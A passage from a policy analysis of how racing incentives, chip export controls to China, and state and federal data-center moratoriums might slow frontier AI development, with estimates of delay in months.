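The thresholds depend heavily on the model's assumption that the speed gained by racing is proportional to the risk taken. If a government instead believes that racing carries only a 1% risk but still gives the same 82% chance of beating a rival that pauses, its threshold for a mutual pause rises from 1.6 to about 38.

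Pausing in the model also differs from a halt, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk. If a halt meant that nobody built it, and a state valued that outcome no more than a safe loss, the threshold would be about 5.7. It would be lower for a state content with the present balance of power.

Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would set C far above all but the highest of these figures. But governments act on their own estimate of the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that this estimate is rising, and cite open letters, polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the founding of government AI safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show that any government's estimate has passed a threshold. One of the examples, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, is no longer in force.

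The model also has only two players, who each choose once. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more states. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Allies are trying to build more

Allied states currently aim to expand compute, and the Carnegie paper argues for this policy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to speed up data center approvals, fast-track one another's AI investments, and secure the chip supply chain together. They oppose stopping construction because they think it would cede the lead to authoritarian states, which they consider more likely to hide accidents and ignore warnings. They also think a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety.

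They say they want to increase the democratic share of AI infrastructure without speeding up the total. Whether their policies would do that depends on what is scarce. If chips are the bottleneck, a data center that opens a year sooner in Germany mostly takes chips from somewhere else. If electricity is the bottleneck, as Microsoft's chief executive has said it is for his company, faster grid connections put more chips to work and speed up frontier development.

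The incentives also favor building data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million over its lifetime. The Trump administration has its own coalition, Pax Silica, but formed it to secure parts of the AI supply chain.

A cap could still use some of the same arrangements. The Biden administration's diffusion rule gave countries different levels of access to advanced chips, based partly on their security relationship with the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest a more durable version that allies might negotiate, with shared standards for data center security. The same agreement could require members to report large training runs or stay within a limit, and members that broke the rules could lose access to chips. But building more data centers first would add to the expensive capacity that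 allies would have to leave idle under a strict cap.

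## Do chip export controls slow the frontier or only the follower?

The United States and its allies already restrict China's access to compute, but not their own. Their export controls limit which AI chips and chipmaking machines Chinese companies can buy. These controls don't limit how fast American developers can grow, so any delay to the frontier would be indirect.

### How the controls work

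The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license to send China any chip above set performance limits. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that suppliers need a license to serve. Other rules cover chipmaking tools, above all ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so that Chinese factories cannot easily make substitutes.

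Export controls work only if officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop banned buyers from renting the same computing power or assembling it from weaker chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

### From the A800 to the H200

The October 2022 rules limited both a chip's processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia blew fuses on its A100 chips to slow their connections but not their processing, and sold the result to China as the A800. Former officials told the policy analyst Gregory Allen, as he recounted in testimony to Congress, that the government had recognized the problem by December 2022. It took until October 2023 to act. By then Chinese customers had bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s,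 a similar version of the H100, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

The 2023 rules replaced the limit on connection speed with one on performance density (processing performance relative to chip area). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) notes that they also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch resale. Nvidia responded with the H20. It has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, but its ample memory bandwidth suits it to inference. China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s before Washington began requiring licenses for them in April 2025.

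In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% charge for the US government. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the reasoning was that selling an older chip might weaken China's drive to make its own, while the newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips over the following six months, and BIS approved 879,868, according to licensing records described by Mathur (2026) in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

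None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that a Commerce official told Congress in July that deliveries had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped deliveries. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so if all the approved chips had shipped, they would have matched Huawei's entire expected output for 2026.

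### Rented chips, Megaspeed and the defense bill

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips rented them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16 November 2026, BIS issued an interim rule against this practice. Suppliers now need a license if they know that chips will go to any data center in the world that gives a company based in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At typical efficiency, a training run of 10^25 operations would take 750 H100s about 13 months.

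The limit counts chips in one data center or in several linked ones, so a developer might stay below it by renting chips in several data centers that share no work. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts. The rule's legal basis is unsettled. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service.

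Still, the rule had effects within days. The Chinese developer Moonshot canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The rule also tightened licensing for chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad, so Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers.

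On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, on the Entity List along with six other Southeast Asian firms. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Smuggling allegations against the company long predated the listing. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025.

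Congress may soon go further. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. A draft that circulated in November would have made the ban permanent.
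- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict more chipmaking tools. The government would negotiate with allies first, then apply the rules to foreign suppliers directly.

None of this was law as of 4 December. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it. As Eastland describes it, the sales ban would also start one generation above the H200.

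### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's estimate counts chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the arithmetic power of one H100.

| Origin | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
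| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analysis also arrived at 2.8 million, by working backward from the computing that Chinese AI seems to need. Its author admits to a lot of guessing, so the agreement adds only a little confidence. Rented chips are the largest item and also the least certain.

Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling, 660,000, combines two methods from its *Diversion and resale* (2026). One starts from publicly alleged cases, corrects for false reports and undetected smuggling, and gives a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales and gives a median of 700,000. Two alleged schemes, Megaspeed's and one that diverted Supermicro servers, account for most of the recorded cases. The greatest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

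Customs figures also suggest that servers are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believes smuggling is happening (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

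Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei's past output also relied on more than 2.9 million chip dies that it obtained from TSMC in violation of the controls, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

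It is harder to estimate how much compute China would have without any controls. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have acquired at least one EUV machine, and so could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. But in written testimony to Congress, the researcher Kyle Chan names poor access to capital alongside export controls as a reason why Chinese start-ups lack compute, so some of the gap with the United States would exist even without the controls.

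### How far the controls set China back

The table converts lost chips into months of delay using the growth rates from earlier, 5x a year for compute and 3x a year for algorithms. The lower figure assumes that Chinese algorithms keep improving at 3x a year, and the higher one assumes that they slow in step with compute.

| Restriction | China's compute without it | With it | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
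| Ending all rental abroad | 2.8 million | 1.8 million | 2 to 3 months |
| Refusing the 880,000 approved chips | 3.7 million | 2.8 million | 1 to 2 months |
| Refusing all 3.4 million requested chips | 6.2 million | 2.8 million | 3.5 to 6 months |

By the same method, smuggling has given China back an estimated two to three months, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips add about half to the compute China obtained by other means. All these figures are rough. Buyers may request more chips than they want, and companies that lose access to rented chips may smuggle more. Much of this compute serves customers or runs recommendation systems rather than training frontier models.

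Larger numbers in the debate often measure something other than model progress. According to TrendForce, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China a "two-to-three-year boost" in computing capacity. That estimate compares the shipment with what Chinese factories could make, so it does not mean that Chinese models would advance by two or three years.

Huang has argued that the restrictions have not slowed China at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He has a commercial interest in that view, but Chinese models do trail by only months. One explanation, from RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that a country short of chips can still concentrate enough of them on a few important training runs. The shortage still leaves it with fewer companies at the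 frontier, fewer models in training at once and less capacity to serve users. RAND expects the controls to matter more as training clusters grow, because concentrating scarce chips gets harder.

Controls on chipmaking tools take effect more slowly than controls on chips, because a missing machine reduces chip output only years later, but they also last longer. Epoch AI expects China to succeed in building its own EUV machines only after 2030, which would keep its factories about one doubling of transistor density behind TSMC for the rest of the decade.

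### Do the refused chips speed up American companies?

Chips that export controls keep out of China can end up in American data centers instead, and some lawmakers want them to. Senator Jim Banks's Gain AI Act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips, but Congress dropped it from the 2025 defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

The size of this effect depends on what limits chip production. The Institute for Progress considers a case in which factories cannot make more of the memory used in both Nvidia's H200 and its newer B200. Making 100,000 H200s for China could then delay about 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is more powerful, the delay would deprive American customers of 1.7 times the processing power that China gained.

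If all 880,000 approved chips were H200s made under those conditions, American customers would lose about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 6.5% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. Refusing the sales would therefore speed up American developers by roughly 9 to 15 days.

The true gain is probably smaller. H200s sold from existing stock take nothing from American buyers, and some of the approved chips came from AMD. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute does not go to the leading developers, so other users might get many of the extra chips. If American data centers are short of electricity, more chips will not help them much.

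Chipmakers have warned of the opposite effect, because lost Chinese sales leave them less money for research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation. So far, then, the controls have probably had little effect on the speed of the frontier, and may have increased it slightly.

### More room to pause

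Controls could delay the frontier by letting the leader stop for longer before China overtakes it. In the earlier example, China starts six months behind, moves at half its usual speed once the leader stops, and needs 12 months to catch up. If controls widen the gap to eight months, China needs 16, so each month added to the gap allows the leader to pause for two more. If a chip shortage also cuts China's speed to two-fifths of normal, it needs 20 months.

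Those months delay the frontier only if the leader uses them to pause. Refusing to export the 880,000 chips would widen the gap by one to two months, which would allow two to four more months of pause, but it might also speed up American progress by 9 to 15 days. On these figures, refusal delays the frontier on average only if the chance that the United States would use the extra months is above about one in eight. If an American pause is nearly impossible, the controls would probably make the frontier arrive slightly sooner.

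Congress is not tightening the controls in order to pause AI development. Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chairman whose approval moved the three bills forward, said as he opened the December hearing with Huang, "Sitting this race out is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

A later government could use the lead differently, but only if the controls were already in place, because chips that China buys now will still be running when a pause begins. People who want a pause in 2029 therefore have a reason to care about chip sales to China in 2026, even if they expect nothing from the present administration.

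### Do controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors chip controls but concedes that they encourage smuggling, methods that need less compute, and a domestic supply chain. There is evidence for all three. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026, with much of the demand coming from companies that used to buy from Nvidia.

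The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei cannot meet that demand, because controls on chipmaking tools limit its production, and that Beijing would protect Huawei's market whatever Washington sold. Beijing's actions support the second claim. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. After the H200 decision, Chinese regulators considered letting companies import Nvidia's chips only if they also bought domestic ones.

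Production figures support the first claim, at least for this decade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold increase in output by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's computing power. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Chinese developers also prefer Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Self-sufficiency is therefore a weak objection to controls meant to support a pause in the next few years, though a stronger one to controls meant to hold back Chinese AI into the 2030s.

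The effect on methods could reach the frontier sooner. Chan says Chinese developers turned to engineering to make up for missing chips, citing DeepSeek's technique for reducing the computing and memory its models need. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) likewise finds that the controls raised costs but China kept innovating with efficient models and better software. Chinese companies publish many of these models openly, so American developers can study the methods and apply them with far more compute. Nobody has measured how much this helps them. American companies also have strong reasons to save compute and might have found many of the same methods anyway.

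### Do controls make an agreement harder?

Controls could worsen relations with Beijing. A China that makes its own chips would also be harder to include in a halt, because an agreement enforced through TSMC and ASML would not cover chips made entirely in China, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes building on chip export controls with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which the countries that produce advanced chips would withhold them from states without safety rules. It argues that the producing countries would not want to supply a state that undercut their own regulation. The tracking that the Chip Security Act requires could also help inspectors, although Nvidia and other companies have called it untested and possibly infeasible.

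Washington could offer to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese restraint. Beijing's cool response to the H200 suggests that older chips would not win much restraint. China might value Blackwell chips more, but selling them would shrink the lead that lets the United States pause without being overtaken.

There is little evidence so far on how chip controls affect diplomacy. The rental rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of the meeting still included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The new control did not end the talks, but neither country has yet been asked in them to limit training, and resentment over chips would matter most if that happened.

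## Can electricity, permits and local opposition hold back AI data centers?

AI chips need buildings with enough power and cooling to run them. In the United States, states, counties and local voters have much of the say over these buildings, and they can act without Congress or the president. By November 2026 they were doing so often. Sunnucks's *Blue blowout* cites a tracker that lists 372 data center moratoriums and 43 permanent bans. Most of these aim to protect electricity bills, water supplies and neighborhoods, so any effect on frontier AI is a by-product.

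### From buying land to switching on the chips

To build a data center, a developer first needs a site and, usually, permission from local officials. Opponents can stop a project at this stage by blocking the permission, voting for a ban or removing the officials. According to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, on 3 November about 67% of voters in Piqua, Ohio, backed a charter amendment aimed at Meta's 1.4-gigawatt (GW) campus there (one GW is about the output of a traditional nuclear reactor). Voters also recalled the mayor and two other commissioners.

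The developer also has to apply for electricity. The grid operator then studies whether its lines can carry the extra load and what upgrades they need. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is studying large requests together in Batch Zero. According to S&P Global, developers will learn how much power they can have in each of their first six years, and will then have 30 days to sign a contract. ERCOT's final report is due by 1 June 2027.

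Grid connections are a bottleneck nationally. The research firm BloombergNEF estimates that the US has never connected more than 7.1 GW of data center capacity in a year (reported in Evans 2026, *Data centers set to eat up 20% of US power by 2035*). Even at that pace, supply could fall 19 GW short by 2035.

State environmental permits can hold up a project that already has land and power. In Texas, every data center needs a stormwater permit, and one that burns gas on site also needs an air permit. A governor who controls the permitting agency can delay construction by having it stop issuing these permits.

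Building a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026). In February, the research firm Sightline Climate found that developers planned to finish 16 GW during 2026 but had only about 5 GW under construction. Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) reported that Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the year's projects to run late because of power constraints, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were also late. But cancellations were rare, with nine in Sightline's database according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

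Delays cost developers more the later they come. Nieboer (2026), in *Election Aftershocks*, estimates that a year's delay costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt if the hardware has been delivered but has no power, compared with under $1 million before construction starts. He expects developers to respond to local opposition by lining up more backup sites. If they do, a county that rejects a data center may only cause it to be built elsewhere.

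### The pauses of 2026

Maine's legislature passed a statewide data center moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it (Bernard, 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*). New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data center permits in June (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul had said in May that the state was not considering a full moratorium. On 14 July she ordered one herself, the first statewide pause in the country (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*).

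Hochul's order applies to new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, and lasts up to a year. It does not go as far as the legislature's bill, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). Many upstate residents and environmental groups want her to sign the bill, Dalban (2026) reported on 2 December in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. Technology companies strongly oppose the bill, and she has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

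Texas matters more for the supply of compute. It accounts for close to 30% of the capacity that Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expect the US to add in 2028. Their article, for the research firm SemiAnalysis, called a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to their forecast. The restrictions there have changed several times:

- **3 August:** Republican Governor Greg Abbott told two state energy agencies to pause approvals of new data centers until an audit was complete, according to the energy journalist John Egan.
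- **21 September:** The state's environmental regulator, TCEQ, froze its own permits. This also caught data centers that planned to generate their own power.
- **3 November:** Abbott lost the election to Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium on all new data centers.
- **17 November:** TCEQ resumed its reviews at Abbott's request. ERCOT kept its hold on new large connections, pending an audit report due by 10 December and a meeting of the state utility regulator on 17 December.
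- **19 January 2027:** Hinojosa has pledged to start a new moratorium on this date and keep it until the legislature passes protections for residents.

The Texas legislature meets from 12 January to 31 May. Republicans hold the state Senate 19–12, so Hinojosa will need a deal with them. If she waits for new rules to take effect in September, the second permit pause will last more than seven months.

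Oregon has also stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centers until July 2027. The incoming governors of Ohio and Georgia have promised pauses too.

In November, local voters decided directly on data centers. The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on the election reference site Ballotpedia, of at least 41 measures in 38 jurisdictions across ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. Cleanview's tally of unofficial returns shows that the side favoring limits won at least 36 of 41 contests, while Sunnucks reports 40 of 41 and Nieboer 44 of 45. Cleanview's figure is the safest because it is a stated minimum, and it is still nearly nine in ten. However, among projects with a reported size, the votes directly affected no more than 1.9 GW.

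Few of these restraints depend on whether AI is dangerous. Bernard, who tracks state bills for an environmental justice group, found that the bills barely mention the downsides of AI itself. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants a pause until data centers use union labor, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy. Hinojosa wants to give communities a voice, protect household bills and end tax incentives. A wealthy AI company could meet most of these conditions by spending more, then build as fast as before without making its models any safer.

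### Exposed capacity and delayed capacity

After the election, Cleanview counted 158.6 GW of planned data centers, 41% of the US total, in nine states whose current or incoming governor had promised or imposed a pause. Texas accounts for 88.4 GW of that. By comparison, 62.7 GW of data centers now operate in the whole country, according to Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America’s Trillion Dollar AI Buildout*.

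Estimates of how much construction will be delayed are far smaller. Barkin and colleagues found that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW in areas with local restrictions in September faced delay. Most of the rest either had legal protection or would not need the affected approval until the pause ended. Barkin and colleagues have since become more worried, mainly because of Texas. In *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election*, Doan, Ford and Eckhouse quote an analyst at GLJ Research who considers about 13 GW in Texas immediately exposed and expects projects that have power but no state permits to be delayed by 12 to 18 months.

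Rystad Energy, another research firm, has published the most complete forecast since the election. It counts a project as delayed if it starts up at least three months late. Rystad expects about 3 GW to be delayed if Texas imposes a new pause that lasts until September 2027. If the pauses continue for another year, more than 10 GW would be delayed, and the US would have about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW.

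| What the figure counts | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Planned in states whose governors promised or imposed a pause | 158.6 GW | Cleanview |
| Inside local restrictions in September | About 20 GW | Barkin and colleagues |
| Immediately exposed in Texas | About 13 GW | Doan and colleagues |
| Delayed by local restrictions | About 1.5 GW | Barkin and colleagues |
| Delayed if a new Texas pause lasts until September 2027 | About 3 GW | Rystad Energy |
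| Delayed if the pauses last another year | Over 10 GW | Rystad Energy |
| Missing at the end of 2029 if the pauses last another year | About 7 GW | Rystad Energy |

One reason for the difference is that developers would never have built much of the planned capacity. They have announced 300 GW for 2027 to 2030, but Rystad expects them to build only 121 GW. Of that, only 16% still needs an approval that a pause could withhold. Some developers may also apply early for stormwater permits during the two months between the Texas restart and Hinojosa's inauguration, so that they can clear land before she stops the process again. In that case, Rystad thinks the pause could delay as little as 1.5 GW.

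The forecast could also be too low. It assumes that agencies issue approvals about two months after a pause ends. If they take six to eight months to work through the backlog, the 3 GW delay becomes about 7 GW.

The state pauses mostly don't affect projects already under construction. Cleanview counts 56.7 GW of these projects. Dabbs reports in *The election's data center glitch* that another firm, Aterio, counts 86 GW, which a portfolio manager thinks is enough to keep builders busy through 2028. Even by Cleanview's lower count, finishing these projects would nearly double the country's operating data center capacity.

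Rystad thinks tougher terms for reserving power could have a more lasting effect than the moratoriums. From January, Virginia will require new data centers to commit to buying electricity for 14 years and to post up to $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, or $1.5 billion per gigawatt. This will deter developers who have no customer yet. It is less of an obstacle to a leading AI company, because the collateral is small compared with the total investment. Cleanview estimates that 67.4 GW of planned data centers represents over $2 trillion of investment, or about $30 billion per gigawatt.

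### What the missing gigawatts mean for frontier AI

Rystad's 121 GW over four years is about 2.5 GW a month. At that rate, a shortfall of 7 GW equals nearly three months of construction, and 3 GW equals a little over one month.

Frontier training would probably lose much less time than that. The missing 7 GW is 4% of the 177 GW expected at the end of 2029. If the leading developers also had 4% less compute, the growth rates used earlier imply a delay of about five days, or nine if algorithmic research slowed correspondingly. The delay is shorter because three months of building adds little to the country's existing capacity, while the leading developers have been raising their training compute fivefold a year with newer chips, longer runs and a larger share of the supply.

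The loss would be greater if it fell mainly on those developers. If they used a third of all US capacity and the entire shortfall came out of their share, they would have 12% less compute and be delayed by about two and a half weeks, or four weeks if research also slowed. A single company could fare worse than its rivals. Cleanview reports that all of OpenAI's planned data centers are in states whose new governors backed a pause. But if a competitor had enough compute to reach the next milestone on schedule, it would take the lead and frontier progress would be delayed very little.

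The pauses also have a delayed effect. Barkin and colleagues estimate that three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 largest state markets is already under construction, so stopping new projects would mainly reduce the capacity due in 2028 or later. If the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive in 2027 or 2028, the current state measures would probably cause almost no delay.

Ordinary construction problems slow data centers more. According to Rystad, they already push nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. A moratorium slows a project only by the delay it adds beyond those problems. A nine-month permit freeze might not delay a project at all that would have spent those months waiting for a transformer.

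Forecasters also disagree about how much capacity the country will add if there are no further pauses. Rystad's figures imply about 72 GW in 2027 and 2028 together, while Barkin and colleagues expect 62.2 GW in 2028 alone. This difference is much larger than the delay either forecast attributes to the pauses, though some of it may come from how they define capacity.

### On-site power, building elsewhere and existing chips

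**On-site power.** Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants. Natural gas supplies about 80% of this on-site power, according to S&P Global. Oracle has used on-site gas for its Stargate campuses, which are part of OpenAI's data center program, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic recently announced a multibillion-dollar purchase, mostly of gas turbines, for a data center in Texas, according to Hyman and Tilles, in *Will the Senate's BAAJA Bill Let AI Giants Outmuscle Utilities?*

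Some pauses also affect data centers that generate their own power. About half of Texas's planned capacity is at sites that would generate at least some of their own electricity, but the TCEQ freeze applied to those projects too, and air permits take longer to issue than the two months before Hinojosa takes office. ERCOT's hold also applies to any campus that uses both the grid and its own plant. Cleanview counts 56.1 GW of capacity with on-site gas in states where it expects pauses, including 45 GW in Texas.

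Gas plants also take time to build. PJM, the largest US grid operator, warned in a May memo that new gas generation can take at least four years even under optimistic assumptions, according to The Western Journal's *Data Centers Are About to Burn More US Natural Gas*. Small turbines beside a data center may be ready sooner. The Senate recently approved a preliminary version of a bill that Hyman and Tilles say would speed up on-site generation and limit states' ability to block power lines and pipelines. They expect heavy revisions and think the bill may still fail in the House.

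Projects blocked in one place may move to another state or country. The GLJ analyst expects Texas projects that have neither power nor permits to go "to Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere". Candidates who favored moratoriums lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, so developers still have other states to choose from. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) forecasts that large training clusters will move to remote sites with their own power, federal land, and allied markets such as the Nordic countries, Canada and the Gulf. Training can move more easily than inference because training chips don't need to be near customers.

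If developers can find buildings with power abroad for all the chips that factories make, an American pause moves compute elsewhere without reducing the total. The total falls only if chips sit in storage, and going by Nieboer's estimate, leaving a gigawatt's worth of hardware idle would cost $8.4 billion to $14.7 billion a year. Companies would pay a lot for a site in Norway or Malaysia to avoid that. Moving takes time, though, and may put expensive models in places where they are harder to protect from theft.

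A ban on new data centers leaves existing ones running. Owners can replace their chips with newer models that do more work for the same electricity. The leading AI companies can rent compute that other businesses now use, or take chips away from inference. They can also improve the software around a finished model, such as the tools it uses and the programs that check its answers, which takes far less compute than training a new model.

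### A nationwide moratorium

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026, would close several of these gaps. Under Sanders' text, the construction or upgrading of AI data centers "may not commence or proceed" after the law takes effect. Unlike most of the state measures, it would stop projects already under way.

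The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware, whatever its stated purpose. A company could not avoid coverage by splitting a campus into smaller sites, because the bill counts connected sites under common control as one.

The bill's ban on upgrades may matter as much as its ban on construction. Its definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old chips with better ones could count as an illegal upgrade. If courts read it that way, the bill would nearly freeze the amount of AI compute in the United States.

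The moratorium has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass laws that require the federal government to approve AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains from AI, and prevent job losses. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to provide union jobs and get the consent of affected communities. One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

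To keep development from moving abroad, the bill would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Existing export controls target China and a few other countries, but this ban would apply to nearly every country, including Britain and Japan, because none is known to have laws covering everything the bill lists. It would also cover resale from one foreign country to another.

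Together, the two bans would leave most new American AI chips without a legal destination, so the bill would come much closer to pausing chip production than its title suggests. Its reach would depend partly on whether the Commerce Department could apply it to chips shipped directly from Taiwanese factories to foreign buyers. Chipmakers might cut production, or they might store chips until the moratorium ended, which would create an overhang.

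If the bill stopped growth in the leading developers' compute for a year, the simple formula gives a delay of seven months. The developers could cut this to about four months by doubling their share of existing chips, but it would return to around seven if algorithmic research slowed in step with compute. A second year without growth would add seven months or more, because the developers could not double their share again. These estimates are many times larger than those for the state pauses, but they assume that the export ban works and that no rival overtakes the American companies.

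The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Trump supports data center construction and could veto it, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Representative Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national moratorium in June, but Long and Webb found in July that the idea had not gained broad support among congressional Democrats. Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer said a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China".

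### The dispute over data center bans as AI safety policy

Sanders' announcement divided people who share his fear of superintelligence. In an online debate that March, one critic argued that a year-long freeze, which he thought very unlikely, might delay frontier AI by only months. He said existing data centers would keep running, companies would spend their money on better research or power supplies for later, and China would not have to stop. He also doubted that a moratorium could survive industry lobbying without much broader public support.

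His larger worry was that voters and politicians might come to see AI safety as part of a left-wing environmental campaign, which would make later proposals to control compute harder to pass. Much of the opposition to data centers concerns water and energy, and he found many of those arguments weak. He preferred a treaty against superintelligence, verified by monitoring data centers. But he conceded that a delay of 6 to 12 months could be valuable if it pushed important decisions past the 2028 presidential election.

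In a separate discussion of Sanders' announcement, participants estimated how much a stop to hardware growth would slow AI. One guessed that about half of algorithmic progress comes from growing hardware, so progress without it might run at a quarter of its normal speed. Another tested this with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, using one member's assumptions. Without a stop, the model put the Automated Coder milestone in 2030. Stopping growth in training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 moved it to 2039, while stopping at the start of 2029 moved it only to March 2031.

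Even the later stop lengthened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1.3 years to about four. But this is an upper limit on the delay from a data center ban, because the model run stops all growth in compute, including growth from replacing old chips or outbidding other users.

Another participant in that discussion responded to a worry about China by suggesting that the United States has far more compute and could stop adding to it for some time without falling behind. Under a construction ban, American researchers could keep training models on the chips they have, so China would need longer to catch up than the year or so that the AI Futures Project estimates for a complete American halt.

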